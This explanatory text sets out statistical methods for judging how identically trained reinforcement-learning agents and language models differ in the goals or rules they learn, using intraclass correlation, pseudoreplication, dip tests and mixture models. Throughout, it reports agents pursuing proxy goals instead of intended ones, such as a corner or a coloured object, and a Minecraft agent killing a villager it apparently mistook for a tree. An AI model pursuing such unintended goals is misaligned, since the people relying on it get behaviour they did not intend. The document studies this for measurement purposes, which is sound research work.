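Ramanauskas and Şimşek did not analyse whether the agents learned shape, although they had some of the data needed. One of their 11 pairings was a white line and a white gem. Results from that pairing would still be inconclusive, because a line and a gem may also differ in size. A better test would include several shapes of equal area, some of them new to the agent.

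Their search for outliers also makes the rate of "1 in 500" hard to interpret. Each of the 22 measures must have a highest and a lowest agent, so as many as 44 agents could be the most extreme on something even if none were really unusual. Agent-439's preference is probably not a measurement error, since it was strong over 1,000 mazes. But Ramanauskas and Şimşek decided that this behaviour was notable after seeing the data. Estimating how often it occurs would require defining it first and then training new agents. The true rate is also very uncertain because they found only one case in 512.

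Ramanauskas and Şimşek give few counts in their written results, mostly describing the groups as "most", "many" or "several" agents. They plot each agent as a dot but do not report a proxy share for any group. They released their code, trained agents and test data, so other researchers can calculate the shares.

The seed controlled both the initial weights and the training mazes, so the study can't show which of them caused the agents' goals to differ. The finding that the goals differ doesn't depend on separating the two, because both vary randomly between ordinary training runs.

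The toy environment is a more serious limitation. Ramanauskas and Şimşek note that real images rarely contain colours that appear in only one or two channels. In a photograph, a yellow bus differs from its surroundings in all three, so an agent would have less opportunity to depend on one. They also suspect that their mazes were too uniform for agents to learn meaningful general rules, and expect more complex agents to show real preferences between colour and shape. The mechanism may therefore be specific to these mazes. The broader finding, that runs can differ when several cues earn the same reward, should apply to any task with such cues.

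### Later studies

No later study seems to have trained as many agents identically to compare their goals. Abdel Sadek and colleagues had enough computing time to do so. Their main experiments took 1,200 GPU-hours, nearly twice the estimate for the 1,012 maze agents, and their simplest runs took about 40 minutes each, as the maze agents did, although the processors may not have been comparable. They used the time to test three environments, five training methods and many mixtures of levels, with eight seeds per setting in the corner maze. They report the average over seeds and its standard error, which suits their question of which method works better. However, an average return of 0.5 could come from eight mediocre agents or from four that found the cheese and four that ignored it.

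Brown and Young used a single seed for each of their 298 agents. They argue that the many combinations of shapes and colours provide symmetries that serve a similar role to extra seeds. That is reasonable for finding tendencies that hold across sequences, but a difference between any two agents could still come from the sequence or from the seed.

Brown and Young's finding that shape guides agents more than colour seems to conflict with the colour-channel explanation, but part of the difference may come from the mazes. The walls in their mazes are black, as were a third of the objects that agents first learned to reach, so those agents could tell their goal from a wall only by its shape. The networks also differed, and Brown and Young attribute the role of shape to the built-in tendencies of the type they used. The conflict is also smaller if most of the 512 white-line agents had learned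 shape too, as their choices suggest.

Şimşek also worked on *Interpretability in Action* (Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues, 2024), a study of a far larger agent called VPT. VPT is a network with 250 million parameters that plays Minecraft. Its developers trained it on 70,000 hours of video of people playing, then with reinforcement learning for more than 230,000 hours of game time. It usually starts a game by chopping down a tree. Jucys and colleagues placed a villager in brown clothes under some tree leaves and kept it from moving. In roughly 30% of episodes, the agent punched the villager to death, apparently mistaking it for a tree trunk. They studied only one trained network, so the 30% describes how one agent varies between episodes. How often a retrained VPT would attack the villager is unknown.

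## Does a 70% proxy rate mean 70% of agents, or every agent 70% of the time?

VPT's 30% describes a single agent, but a rate pooled over many agents is harder to interpret. Suppose 20 agents trained with the same recipe play 100 distinguishing episodes each and pursue the proxy in 1,400 of the 2,000. The same 70% pooled rate would result if 14 agents always pursued the proxy and 6 never did, or if every agent pursued it 70% of the time.

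The agents' individual scores distinguish the two populations. If 70% of agents always take the proxy and the rest never do, every score is 100% or 0%. If every agent takes it 70% of the time, scores over 100 trials have a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), about 4.6 points, so most lie between 61% and 79%. A team with 20 agents from the first population could discard 14 and keep the 6 that never take the proxy, while a team with the second population would have no such agent.

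Published rates often aren't broken down by agent, so readers can't check this. For example, Langosco and colleagues reported an 89% preference for the yellow gem without giving each agent's rate. They remarked that behaviour was consistent across seeds, which suggests that the agents had similar rates, but the 89% figure alone can't confirm it.

Trained agents show both patterns, at least in their game scores. *Let's Play Again* (Clary, Foley and colleagues, 2019) trained ten agents per algorithm on each of five Atari games, changing only the seed, and had every agent play 100 games. In Space Invaders, the scores formed two clusters only when pooled across all ten agents. With one algorithm on Q\*bert, each agent's own scores formed two clusters, and agents rarely scored near the overall mean of about 2,425 points. In another group, all ten agents had much the same wide range of scores.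 A researcher who sampled only a few games from each agent could have mistaken that variation for a difference between seeds.

### Dividing the variance

Let *p* be one agent's long-run rate of taking the proxy, and μ the average of *p* over all the agents that the recipe could produce. Score each episode 1 if the agent takes the proxy and 0 if it doesn't. The law of total variance divides the variance of these outcomes into two parts:

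μ(1 − μ) = E[p(1 − p)] + Var(p),

where E is the average over agents. The first term on the right is within-agent variation and the second is between-run variation. The left side depends only on μ, so at a 70% rate the total is always 0.21. If 14 agents always take the proxy and 6 never do, p(1 − p) is zero for every agent and all of the 0.21 is between runs. If every agent has the same 70% rate, all of it is within agents. No statistic computed from the pooled outcomes alone can distinguish the two.

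The intraclass correlation is the between-run share of the total:

ρ = Var(p) / (μ(1 − μ)).

*Multilevel analysis quantifies variation in the experimental effect* (Aarts, Dolan and colleagues, 2015) uses the same ratio for neuroscience data, where measurements cluster within cells or animals. The ratio, ρ, runs from 0, when all agents have the same rate, to 1, when each agent either always or never takes the proxy. If a randomly chosen agent takes the proxy in one episode, the chance that it does so in the next is μ + ρ(1 − μ). With μ at 70%, that chance is 70% if ρ is 0, 85% if ρ is 0.5, and 100% if ρ is 1.

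### Effective sample size

Episodes from the same agent give partly redundant information about the recipe. With *n* episodes per agent, the variance of the pooled rate is 1 + (n − 1)ρ times what it would be if the episodes were independent. The effective sample size is the total number of episodes divided by this factor, which is called the design effect. The table shows this calculation for 20 agents with 100 episodes each and a pooled rate of 70%.

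| Intraclass correlation | Design effect | Effective sample size | Standard error of the 70% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2,000 | 1.0 points |
| 0.01 | 1.99 | 1,005 | 1.4 points |
| 0.1 | 10.9 | 183 | 3.4 points |
| 0.5 | 50.5 | 40 | 7.3 points |
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 10.2 points |

When 14 agents always take the proxy and 6 never do, the experiment therefore contains 20 pieces of information about the recipe, not 2,000. Further testing of the same agents adds little. At a correlation of 0.5, 20 agents can never be worth more than 40 independent episodes, however long they play. (How to divide a fixed budget between runs and episodes is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

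Small correlations matter too when each agent plays many episodes. According to *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials*, a correlation of 0.01 multiplies the standard error by 3.3 when each cluster has 1,000 observations. Ramanauskas and Şimşek ran 1,000 episodes per agent and test.

*On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) applies the same reasoning to methods that remove the influence of chosen data from a trained model. These methods include random steps, so researchers can train one model and repeat the unlearning many times. But for many methods, the result varied substantially with the original training seed, and repeating the unlearning on one model could not average out this variation.

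### Treating episodes as replicates

Calculating a standard error from 2,000 episodes as if they were independent is pseudoreplication. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* (Lazic, 2010) illustrates the error with two rats from a population whose true mean is 50, each measured ten times. Treating the 20 measurements as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of 32.9 to 40.2, which excludes the true mean. Using one average per rat gives −46.3 to 119.4, which is too wide to be useful but correctly reflects how little can be learned from two rats.

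Lazic found clear pseudoreplication in 12% of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected it in another 36%. He defines the experimental unit as the smallest entity a researcher can assign to a different treatment. When the treatments are training recipes, that unit is the training run, because a researcher can't give two episodes of one trained agent different recipes.

The error can make equally good recipes look different. In Lazic's example, a comparison of two groups with ten observations each and an intraclass correlation of 0.30 gives a false positive 37% of the time instead of the intended 5%. A researcher who trained one agent from each of two equally good recipes and tested each agent ten times would face the same odds. By the same calculation, testing each agent for 100 episodes would raise the false-positive rate to about 77%, because more testing measures the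 chance difference between the two agents more precisely.

The simplest remedy is to compute one score per agent and treat those scores as the data. Abdel Sadek and colleagues do this when they report standard errors over seeds. Aarts and colleagues prefer a multilevel model because averaging discards information. A multilevel model keeps the individual observations and estimates the variation within and between agents.

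### Testing for extra spread and correcting for noise

Data are overdispersed when they vary more than a model predicts. Here the model is that all agents share one rate, and the test compares the agents' scores with the spread expected from episode noise:

X² = Σ n(p̂ᵢ − p̂)² / (p̂(1 − p̂)),

where p̂ᵢ is agent *i*'s score and p̂ is the pooled rate. If 20 agents share one rate, X² averages about 19 and exceeds 30 only one time in twenty. If 14 agents always take the proxy and 6 never do, it is 2,000. The test can miss small differences. If the agents' true rates have a standard deviation of 4.6 points, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.01 in the table, 20 agents with 100 episodes each would reveal it only about 70% of the time.

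The observed spread always overstates the true one, because it includes episode noise. To correct it, subtract the average noise variance from the variance S² of the agents' scores:

estimated Var(p) = S² − average of p̂ᵢ(1 − p̂ᵢ) / (n − 1).

Suppose that the 20 scores average 70% and have a standard deviation of 10 points. S² is then 0.0100, of which noise accounts for about 0.0020. The remaining 0.0080 corresponds to a true standard deviation of about 8.9 points. The correlation between episodes from the same agent is 0.0080 / 0.21, or 0.04, so the 2,000 episodes give about as much information about the average rate as 420 independent ones. With only ten episodes per agent, noise alone would produce a standard deviation of 14.5 points, so an observed 10 points would be no evidence that the agents differ.

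The beta-binomial model describes the whole distribution of rates. It assumes that training draws each agent's rate *p* from a beta distribution with parameters α and β, and that the agent then takes the proxy in each episode with probability *p*. The probability that an agent takes the proxy in *k* of *n* episodes is

P(k) = C(n, k) · B(k + α, n − k + β) / B(α, β),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* episodes from *n* and B is the beta function. The mean rate is α/(α + β) and the intraclass correlation is 1/(α + β + 1). Fitting the model means finding the α and β that make the observed counts most probable. Values of 69.3 and 29.7 describe agents that nearly all have rates near 70%, with a correlation of 0.01. Values of 1.4 and 0.6 have the same mean but a correlation of 0.33, with rates spread widely and piled up near 100%. The model cannot represent two clusters at, say,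 20% and 80%, so detecting clusters requires the methods described in the next section.

Both the test and the correction assume that episodes are independent. They aren't when all agents play the same levels, as they should for a fair comparison. If every agent responds to maze layouts in the same way, each will take the proxy in the same 70 of 100 mazes and score exactly 70%. Subtracting 4.6 points for noise would then overcorrect and could hide small real differences between agents. Repeating levels avoids this by measuring the noise directly.

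### Repeating the same level

Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, trained 30 agents of each of two designs to pick up a red ball in a small grid world. He then replayed each trained agent three times on every test map, with its weights fixed and new random numbers for its moves. The model for the outcome of seed *s* on map *m* in replay *r* is

y(s, m, r) = μ + a(s) + b(m) + ab(s, m) + e(s, m, r).

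We can use the replays to estimate a separate variance for each term after the mean. The study measured success, but the same division would work for the choice between two goals.

| Term | What a large variance would mean for goals |
|---|---|
| Seed, a(s) | Some runs pursue the proxy more than others on the same levels |
| Map, b(m) | Some layouts draw every agent toward the proxy |
| Seed and map together, ab(s, m) | Agents follow different rules about layouts |
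| Replay, e(s, m, r) | An agent's choice on a given level is partly random |

Reveron-Fonseca also tested a yes-or-no verdict that counted an agent as having "acquired" the task if its success rate reached at least 75% at two checks in a row. Evaluation noise accounted for 76% of the differences between agents on this verdict. He estimates that detecting a 10-point gap between the designs takes about ten pairs of agents using final success rates and about a hundred using the verdict. Labelling agents as proxy-seekers after a few episodes each would carry the same risk, since some labels would change if the evaluation were repeated.

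Two replays per level are enough to estimate the noise. If an agent takes the proxy on a level with probability *q*, two replays disagree with probability 2q(1 − q), so the noise variance can be estimated as half the disagreement rate. For example, if an agent takes the proxy 70% of the time and its replays disagree on 12% of levels, the noise variance is 0.06 out of a total variance of 0.21. The other 0.15, about 71%, comes from differences between levels.

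Noise can come from the agent or from the environment. An agent usually samples its moves from the policy's probabilities, but researchers can also make it act greedily, always taking the most probable move. Differences between greedy replays of a level must come from the environment, while differences that appear only with sampling come from the agent's moves. Clary and colleagues left out the randomly repeated actions that researchers often add to Atari games, so sampled moves probably caused much of the variation they saw within agents.

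Choosing moves greedily can also change an agent's apparent goal. An agent that gives the path to the proxy a probability of 55% at every fork will take it about 55% of the time if it samples its moves, but every time if it always picks the most probable one. A preference score therefore applies only to agents that choose moves the way the tested agents did.

The size of each source of variance differs between recipes and tasks. *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026) divides the variance of game and control scores among the task, the configuration, the training seed and the evaluation episode. On tasks with a fixed set of actions, training noise accounted for a smaller share of the variance in some versions of the algorithm than in others, although evaluation noise was comparable. In *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026), a study of agents that act by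 clicking, re-evaluating a saved model always gave the same result. The training seed explained at most 10% of the variance, and most of the rest came from which data the researchers had drawn and from unexplained differences between runs. A repeatable agent can still pursue one object in some layouts and another elsewhere, so zero evaluation noise does not imply a constant goal.

### A choice that depends on the layout

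A rate of about 70% can belong to a single agent, as it did in the study by Mini and colleagues. Their agent chose between the cheese and the top-right corner partly according to the maze's layout. In training, the cheese was always within the top-right 5 × 5 squares. The researchers then ran one episode in each of 10,000 random mazes and kept the 5,239 in which the cheese was outside that region and the paths to the cheese and to the corner separated at some fork. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them.

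Always guessing that the agent would reach the cheese would therefore be right 71.4% of the time. Mini and colleagues predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy using three features of the maze: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, and the number of steps from the fork to the cheese. The agent was less likely to reach the cheese when any of these was larger. When the researchers lengthened the path to the cheese in one maze while keeping the straight-line distances fixed, the agent became far less likely to pursue it, which is good evidence that path length affects the choice.

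The remaining 17.6% of predictions, which were wrong, could be due to features missing from the model or to random moves. One episode per maze isn't enough to tell these causes apart. Running each maze twice would put bounds on the error due to randomness. If the two runs ended differently in 10% of the mazes, even someone who understood perfectly how the agent uses the layout would guess wrong in 5% to 10% of all mazes.

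Random moves can also make an agent look as if it follows a layout rule. Peli Grietzer, who carried out the statistical analysis, points out that a distant cheese requires a longer chain of correct random moves. If an agent has a 2% chance of turning away for good at each step, it will reach a cheese 5 steps away 90% of the time and one 30 steps away only 55% of the time, although its preference for both is equally strong. In the edited mazes, the researchers therefore looked at the probability of the first move toward the cheese at the fork, which doesn't depend on the length of the chain.

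Of the three features, the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese has the weakest support. Dropping it did not reduce accuracy when Grietzer repeated the analysis on another 10,000 mazes. It also had no consistent effect when the researchers fitted the model to 13 networks, each trained with the cheese in a region of a different size. In all 13, cheese-seeking fell with more steps to the cheese and with a greater distance between the cheese and the corner. Each training recipe produced only one network, so the comparison shows that similar layout rules arise under different recipes, but not how much the rule varies with the seed.

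### Three kinds of 50% agent

Several of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's capable agents scored 50%. An agent with that score may choose at random at each fork, follow a rule such as "take the nearer object", or start toward one object and then change course. The tests used one episode per maze, so the scores can't show which explanation is right, but replays and a map of the policy could.

| Agent | Two sampled replays of one level | Policy across one maze |
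|---|---|---|
| Chooses at random | Disagree about half the time | Nearly even probabilities at the fork, firm ones beyond it |
| Follows a layout rule | Almost always agree | Firm probabilities toward one object, which differs between mazes |
| Switches goals on the way | May agree or disagree | Moves toward one object in part of the maze and away from it elsewhere |

Grietzer notes that an agent's first choice at the fork can't by itself show whether the agent has the same goal at every step. In their original post on the maze agent, Mini and colleagues instead placed the agent on every square of a maze and drew its move probabilities as arrows. In one maze, the arrows led toward the corner from a square only three squares from the cheese. Such a map is complete for agents without memory, like this one and those of Ramanauskas and Şimşek, because their move probabilities depend only on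 the current image. An agent with memory could act differently on the same square depending on how it got there, so mapping its behavior would require whole episodes.

The object scores that Brown and Young fitted can't distinguish these agents either, because the same probability of picking one object over another describes equally well an agent that chooses at random and one that follows layout rules.

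### What a test of one agent predicts

What we can learn from testing an agent depends on where the variation lies. If the variation is almost entirely between runs, a few episodes are enough to predict what that agent will do next, but we learn little about a retrained agent. If it comes entirely from random choice within agents, we can learn the rate for every agent from the same training recipe by testing one, but we can't predict what that agent will do in its next episode.

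Most cases lie between these extremes, where results from other agents help to interpret a test of one agent. In the beta-binomial model, an agent that has taken the proxy in *k* of *n* episodes will take it next time with probability (α + k)/(α + β + n). Suppose an agent has played ten episodes without taking the proxy, and its recipe averages 70%. If earlier runs gave α = 1.4 and β = 0.6, the agent's predicted rate falls to 12%. If they gave α = 69.3 and β = 29.7, it falls only to 64%, because agents from that recipe hardly differ and the ten episodes without the proxy were probably luck.

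These predictions hold only for levels like those in the test. An agent that follows a layout rule is highly predictable on a level it has already played, but its overall proxy rate can change sharply when the mix of levels changes. Suppose an agent takes the proxy whenever the intended object is more than ten steps away, which happens in 70% of the test mazes. In larger mazes, where the object is nearly always farther than that, it will take the proxy almost every time. Testing at several distances would reveal this, while running more episodes in the original mazes would only narrow the confidence interval around 70%.

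If an agent switches goals, the result depends on when the episode stops. Ramanauskas and Şimşek stopped their tests at the agent's first contact with an object. If the agent could continue, the first object it touched might not be the one it pursued for most of the episode.

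## Do agents' goals fall into separate groups or along a scale?

Two recipes can have the same average preference score and produce very different agents. For example, one recipe might yield 70 agents that take the proxy in 95% of test episodes and 30 that take it in 5%, while another yields 100 agents spread evenly between 36% and 100%. Both average 68%. In the first case, the scores are bimodal and no agent behaves like the average, so it is more useful to report the share of agents in each group and how each group behaves. In the second, the scores are graded, and the average and spread describe the agents well, but the proxy share depends on the cut-off.

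If the agents form two groups, a team can keep the 30 that rarely take the proxy and look for what determines which group a run ends up in.

Reinforcement learning produces both separate groups and graded differences. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives an example in which the average return is about −425, although most agents earn about −450 and some earn −250. If those were the only two outcomes, about one agent in eight would earn −250. Shah and colleagues describe a graded case in which agents collect apples and also shields, which protect them from monsters. The possible goals range from always wanting shields to wanting them only when monsters are present. Agents trained on short episodes, where monsters were nearly always present, collected fewer shields once the monsters were gone, but cut back less than agents trained on longer episodes. Because this compares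 agents trained differently, it shows that an agent's goal can lie partway along a scale, but not how identically trained agents are spread along it.

### What a handful of runs can show

If 70% of a recipe's runs fall in one group and 30% in the other, the chance that five runs all land in the same group is 0.7⁵ + 0.3⁵, or about 17%. With three runs the chance is 37%, and with ten it is about 3%. In another 39% of five-run experiments, exactly one run would land in a different group from the other four, and a researcher could easily dismiss it as a failed run.

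*The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) used 250 runs per setting to plot the distribution of scores for DQN, a standard algorithm that learns the value of each action. Many of the distributions were skewed or bimodal. In a simulated moon-landing game, most runs at one setting did well and a long tail did badly. With three seeds, the most likely result would have been three good runs, whose average would not have reflected the bad ones.

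### Plots and smoothing

The simplest tool is a plot with one dot per run. It needs no assumptions, but dots with the same score cover each other, especially at 0% and 100%, where many agents may tie. Stacking the dots or shifting them slightly sideways fixes this. Random variation between episodes can also hide groups. If each agent plays only ten episodes, the scores of groups with true rates of 60% and 80% will overlap heavily, because each score has a standard error of 13 to 15 points.

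Kernel density estimation turns the dots into a smooth curve. It places a small bump at each score and adds up the bumps:

f(x) = (1 / (N·h)) Σ K((x − xᵢ) / h),

where N is the number of runs, xᵢ is the score of run *i*, K is the shape of the bump (usually a normal curve), and h is its width, called the bandwidth. The number of peaks depends on h. Two equal, tight groups at 20% and 80% merge into one peak once the bandwidth reaches 30 points, half the distance between them. With a bandwidth of 1 point, ten runs might produce ten peaks. One test for separate groups uses this dependence directly. As *The UU-test for Statistical Modeling of Unimodal Data* (2020) explains, needing heavy smoothing to get a single peak is itself a sign of several.

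Smoothing works poorly at the ends of the scale. A bump centred on 100% puts half its weight above 100%, where no score is possible, so a group of perfect scorers looks half as tall as it should. The curves can also hide rare runs. In the study of DQN, at least one run on the Mountain Car task returned about −200, but its bump was too small to see in a curve drawn from 250 runs.

### The dip test

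Hartigan's dip test measures how far the scores are from any distribution with a single peak. Hartigan and Hartigan (1985), in *The Dip Test of Unimodality*, defined the statistic as

D = min over G of max over x of |F(x) − G(x)|,

where F(x) is the fraction of runs that score x or less and G is any such curve for a distribution with one peak. A single-peaked G gets steeper up to the peak and flatter after it, and it can jump only at the peak itself.

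Suppose that half of the runs score exactly 0% and half exactly 100%. F jumps from 0 to ½ at the bottom of the scale, stays flat, and jumps to 1 at the top. G can jump at only one of these points and must be continuous at the other, so it differs from F by at least ¼ there. The dip is therefore ¼, the largest possible value. If two tight groups are well separated, the dip is about half the smaller group's share of the runs.

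To get a p-value, researchers compute how often the same number of scores drawn from a uniform distribution would give a dip at least as large. The uniform distribution is the usual reference because it has no real peak, so it is about the hardest single-peaked distribution to tell from one with several peaks. In a simulation by the R Project (2024), the 5% cut-off for 100 runs is 0.051. A tight minority of 10 runs in 100 gives a dip of about 0.05, just below the cut-off, so a test on 100 runs may not detect a group smaller than a tenth of the population.

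The dip needed for a significant result rises as the number of runs falls. A dip of 0.060 gives a p-value of about 0.01 for 100 scores, but 0.087 for a set of 63 scores in Mächler's *Dip Test Distributions, P-values, and other Explorations*. With three different scores the dip is always 1/6, so the test needs at least four. *Z-Dip* (2025) rescales the statistic so that one threshold works for every sample size, but this doesn't add information to a small sample. Cheng and Hall describe the standard test as very conservative, so a high p-value is weak evidence that the agents form a single group.

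Tied scores cause the opposite error, making identical agents appear to fall into separate groups. The MIT lecture notes *Unimodality and the Dip Statistic* (2012) prove that the dip is at least half the share of agents in the second-largest set of tied scores. If 100 identical agents each choose the proxy with 50% probability over ten episodes, about 25 will score 50%, about 20 will score 40%, and about 20 will score 60%. The dip is then at least about 0.10, twice the cut-off. With 1,000 episodes each, the ties mostly disappear.

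Converting scores into yes-or-no labels can make a continuous population look like two separate groups. If we label each agent a proxy-seeker when its score exceeds 50%, an evenly spread population becomes two equal groups at 0 and 1, which gives the maximum dip of 0.25. Making agents always take their most probable move can have a similar effect, because it turns slight preferences into complete ones. The dip test should therefore use the least processed score available.

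### Mixture models

A mixture model assumes that each run comes from one of several groups. With two groups, the probability density of a score x is

w · Normal(x; μ₁, σ₁) + (1 − w) · Normal(x; μ₂, σ₂),

where w is the share of runs in one group and each group has its own mean μ and standard deviation σ. Unlike the dip test, the fit estimates the summary we want, the shares and the behaviour within each group. To decide whether two groups are better than one, researchers often compare the Bayesian information criterion,

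BIC = k · ln N − 2 · ln L,

where k is the number of fitted parameters and L is the probability density of the data under the fitted model. Lower is better. Two groups take five parameters and one group takes two, so with 100 runs the second group must raise 2 · ln L by more than 3 · ln 100, or 13.8.

Freeman and Dale (2012), in *Assessing bimodality to detect the presence of a dual cognitive process*, compared such tools in 1,760 simulations, varying the distance between two groups, their shares, the skew and the sample size. When they used Akaike's criterion to choose between one-group and two-group mixtures, it classified nearly all of the distributions as bimodal, because its penalty is only 2 per extra parameter. Skew made this worse, since two normal curves fit a skewed distribution better than one does. BIC has a larger penalty but can also mistake skew for two groups, and scores close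 to 100% are usually skewed because they can't go any higher. The tools can also disagree on small samples. In *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, BIC favoured two groups by 13 points on ten runs, but the dip test gave p = 0.07.

Ties break normal mixtures completely. If several agents score exactly 100%, the fit can shrink one group's standard deviation toward zero, and L grows without limit. A better model works with counts. If an agent takes the proxy in *k* of *n* episodes, the probability of *k* is

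w · BetaBin(k; n, α₁, β₁) + (1 − w) · BetaBin(k; n, α₂, β₂),

where BetaBin is the beta-binomial model, which allows for both episode noise and differences between agents in the same group. A perfect score is then just one of the possible counts, and the model can put agents that scored 6 and 8 out of 10 in the same group. But a single beta distribution can itself pile up at both ends of the scale, when α and β are both below 1. One component may therefore describe a population split between 0% and 100%, so researchers should look at the peaks of the fitted curve as well as the number of components.

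### Hundreds of runs of the same recipe

The most thorough evidence on bimodal outcomes comes from language models. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) studied why some abilities appear suddenly as models get larger. They trained many models that differed only in the seed and examined the whole distribution of results at each model size or mix of training data.

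| Task | Runs per setting | Low group | High group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding numbers longer than those in training | 200 | Fails on longer numbers | Mostly succeeds |
| Counting in sequences twice as long as those in training | 250 | Fails on longer sequences | Mostly succeeds |
| Multiple-choice questions | 80 | Near 0%, no valid answers | 25% or more |
| Turning English statements into questions | 80 | Near 0%, moves the first auxiliary verb | Near 100%, moves the main auxiliary verb |

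For the multiple-choice test, Zhao and colleagues started with Alibaba's Qwen2.5 language models. Training large models from scratch 80 times would have cost too much, so they reset the final attention layer and output layer to random weights and continued training on a mix of news text and exam questions. When exam questions made up 5% of the mix, most models with 0.5 billion parameters scored near 0%. At 10%, their scores formed two groups, and above 20%, all of them scored around or above the 25% expected from guessing. Models with 1.5 billion parameters consistently reached that level at 10%.

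The English task most closely resembles a choice between goals. The models learned to turn "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?", and every training question fit two rules. The linear rule moves the first auxiliary verb, and the hierarchical rule moves the auxiliary of the main clause. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the hierarchical rule gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" and the linear rule gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Because the two rules give different questions here, these test sentences play the same role as distinguishing levels.

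Zhao and colleagues also varied the share of the copied statements whose structures encourage the hierarchical rule. When 10% of the statements had such structures, some seeds scored 0% on the test sentences and others scored 80% to 100%. Even when all of them did, some seeds learned the linear rule. When 90% did, six-layer models split into a large group that scored 100% and a smaller one that scored 0%, while three-layer models formed a single cluster around 70%, and few reached 100%. Zhao and colleagues think the three-layer models lacked the capacity to learn either rule fully. An average score of 70% could therefore come from one cluster of inconsistent models or from a mixture of consistent models that follow different rules, and only the individual scores can distinguish the two.

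Clusters could also be an artefact of the scoring. In the addition task, one wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong, so a small improvement per digit can produce a large jump in accuracy. Zhao and colleagues therefore scored each model by its loss, a continuous measure that rises as the probability the model gave the correct text falls. For each sum, they took the largest loss on any one token (a small unit of text), then averaged these values over all the sums. The models still formed two groups, as did those in the English task. In the multiple-choice task with 10% exam questions, the dip test on the loss gave p < 0.001. With 5%, the loss showed separate groups even among models whose accuracies were all close to 0%.

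The distribution of the Qwen models' overall training loss across 80 seeds had a single, smooth and nearly symmetric peak. The groups were therefore specific to the tested skill, and a developer could not have told from the training loss that they existed or which group a run belonged to.

### A gradual change that looks like a jump

In the addition task, the most common score jumped as the models grew, but the share of runs scoring above 20% rose gradually over most sizes. Each run falls into either a low-scoring or a high-scoring group, so a gradual change in the share of high-scoring runs can look like a sudden breakthrough to someone who trains one model per size.

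Suppose that each training run scores either 0% or 90%, and that the chance of success is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% at four increasing model sizes. The average score rises steadily from 18% to 72%, but a researcher who trains one model of each size sees only scores of 0% or 90%. In 54% of such experiments, the score jumps once and stays high, which looks like a threshold. In another 39%, it drops at least once, which looks like a larger model losing a skill.

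The jump is sometimes real. Zhao and colleagues found that addition models below a minimum size never handled longer numbers, and that a group of successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers or two attention heads per layer. (An attention head is a component that selects which earlier tokens to use.) Most runs succeeded only at larger model sizes, so a single run at each size would have put the threshold too high.

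A counting task shows why the share of runs in a group needs to be reported separately from how those runs behave. As the models got wider, average accuracy fell and then rose again. Average accuracy among successful runs rose throughout, and the fall came entirely from a smaller share of runs succeeding.

The same reasoning applies to experiments that vary the training levels to find where agents stop pursuing a proxy. If agents form two groups, a study with one seed per setting may find a sharp threshold even if the share of agents pursuing the proxy falls gradually. Averaging over eight seeds, as the study of the cheese and the corner did, reduces this risk but hides whether the groups exist.

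### Groups that show up inside the networks

Clusters in a plot of scores are more convincing if a measure other than the scores sorts the models into the same groups. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal et al., 2022) looked for groups in the weights of 100 copies of Google's language model BERT that had been trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the seed, which set the order of the data and the initial weights of the last layer.

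They took pairs of models, A and B, and tested networks whose weights lay on the straight line between them. The barrier at each point is

loss(αA + (1 − α)B) − [α · loss(A) + (1 − α) · loss(B)],

where α runs from 0 to 1. If the barrier stays near zero, the two models lie in the same valley of the loss. If it is high, a ridge separates them. Grouping the models by the largest barrier on any part of the line gave two clusters, one of which contained 12 models.

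Juneja and colleagues then tested the models on sentence pairs that share the same words but don't follow from each other, such as "The dog scared the cat" and "The dog was scared by the cat". The 12 models averaged 9.6% accuracy and the larger cluster averaged 30.1%, so the 12 were relying more on shared words. On ordinary examples, the 12 models were almost as accurate as the larger cluster, at 83.9% against 84.4%. Because the clustering used only the loss on ordinary examples, the difference in behaviour is independent evidence that the groups are real. The larger cluster's scores had a standard deviation of 11 points, so a histogram of the scores might not have shown two groups.

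The groups also seem to persist. In a similar experiment on recognizing duplicate questions, models near the middle of a cluster moved closer to its centre as training continued, while some near the boundary drifted to the larger cluster. But clusters do not always form. Only one of 48 models trained to judge grammar stood apart, and RoBERTa, a relative of BERT with longer initial training, showed no clear clusters. Juneja and colleagues also note that behaviour varies continuously with a model's position, since models near the boundary act a little more like those on the other side.

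In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network's internals could predict which rule it had learned. They trained 270 small models to classify strings of parentheses. In training, every string with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses was also properly nested, so a model could learn to check either property. The test strings, such as "))((())(", had equal numbers but were not properly nested.

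A map of the models' test answers showed one cluster of models that mostly counted and another that mostly checked the nesting. Li and colleagues conclude that following a rule is categorical, not a continuum, but the models' scores support a weaker claim. On the nesting rule, 66 models scored 0%, 28 scored at least 90%, and the other 176 fell in between, some of them close to 0%. The 270 models also came from 18 combinations of depth, width and weight decay (a penalty on large weights), so some of the clustering reflects differences between those combinations. For example, 61 of the 66 models at 0% had only one layer.

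The study's second set of models avoids this problem. Li and colleagues examined 79 models trained on the English question task with one recipe, and these too separated into linear and hierarchical clusters. Using only ordinary sentences on which both rules agree, they looked for an attention head that focused on the main auxiliary verb. Of the models with such a head, 76% followed the hierarchical rule, and 85% of the models that followed that rule had such a head. Disabling the heads barely changed the models' answers, so although the heads are a sign of the rule, they probably don't implement it.

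### Scores in the middle

An intermediate score can also hide a rule that nobody was looking for. Li and colleagues found 18 one-layer models that scored about 55% on the parentheses test. All 18 accepted strings that began with an opening parenthesis and rejected the rest, and about 55% of the test strings began with a closing one. The score alone might suggest a weak preference for nesting, but the models gave nearly identical answers to individual strings. Comparing agents level by level would reveal a shared hidden rule in a maze, because the agents would choose the same object on the same levels.

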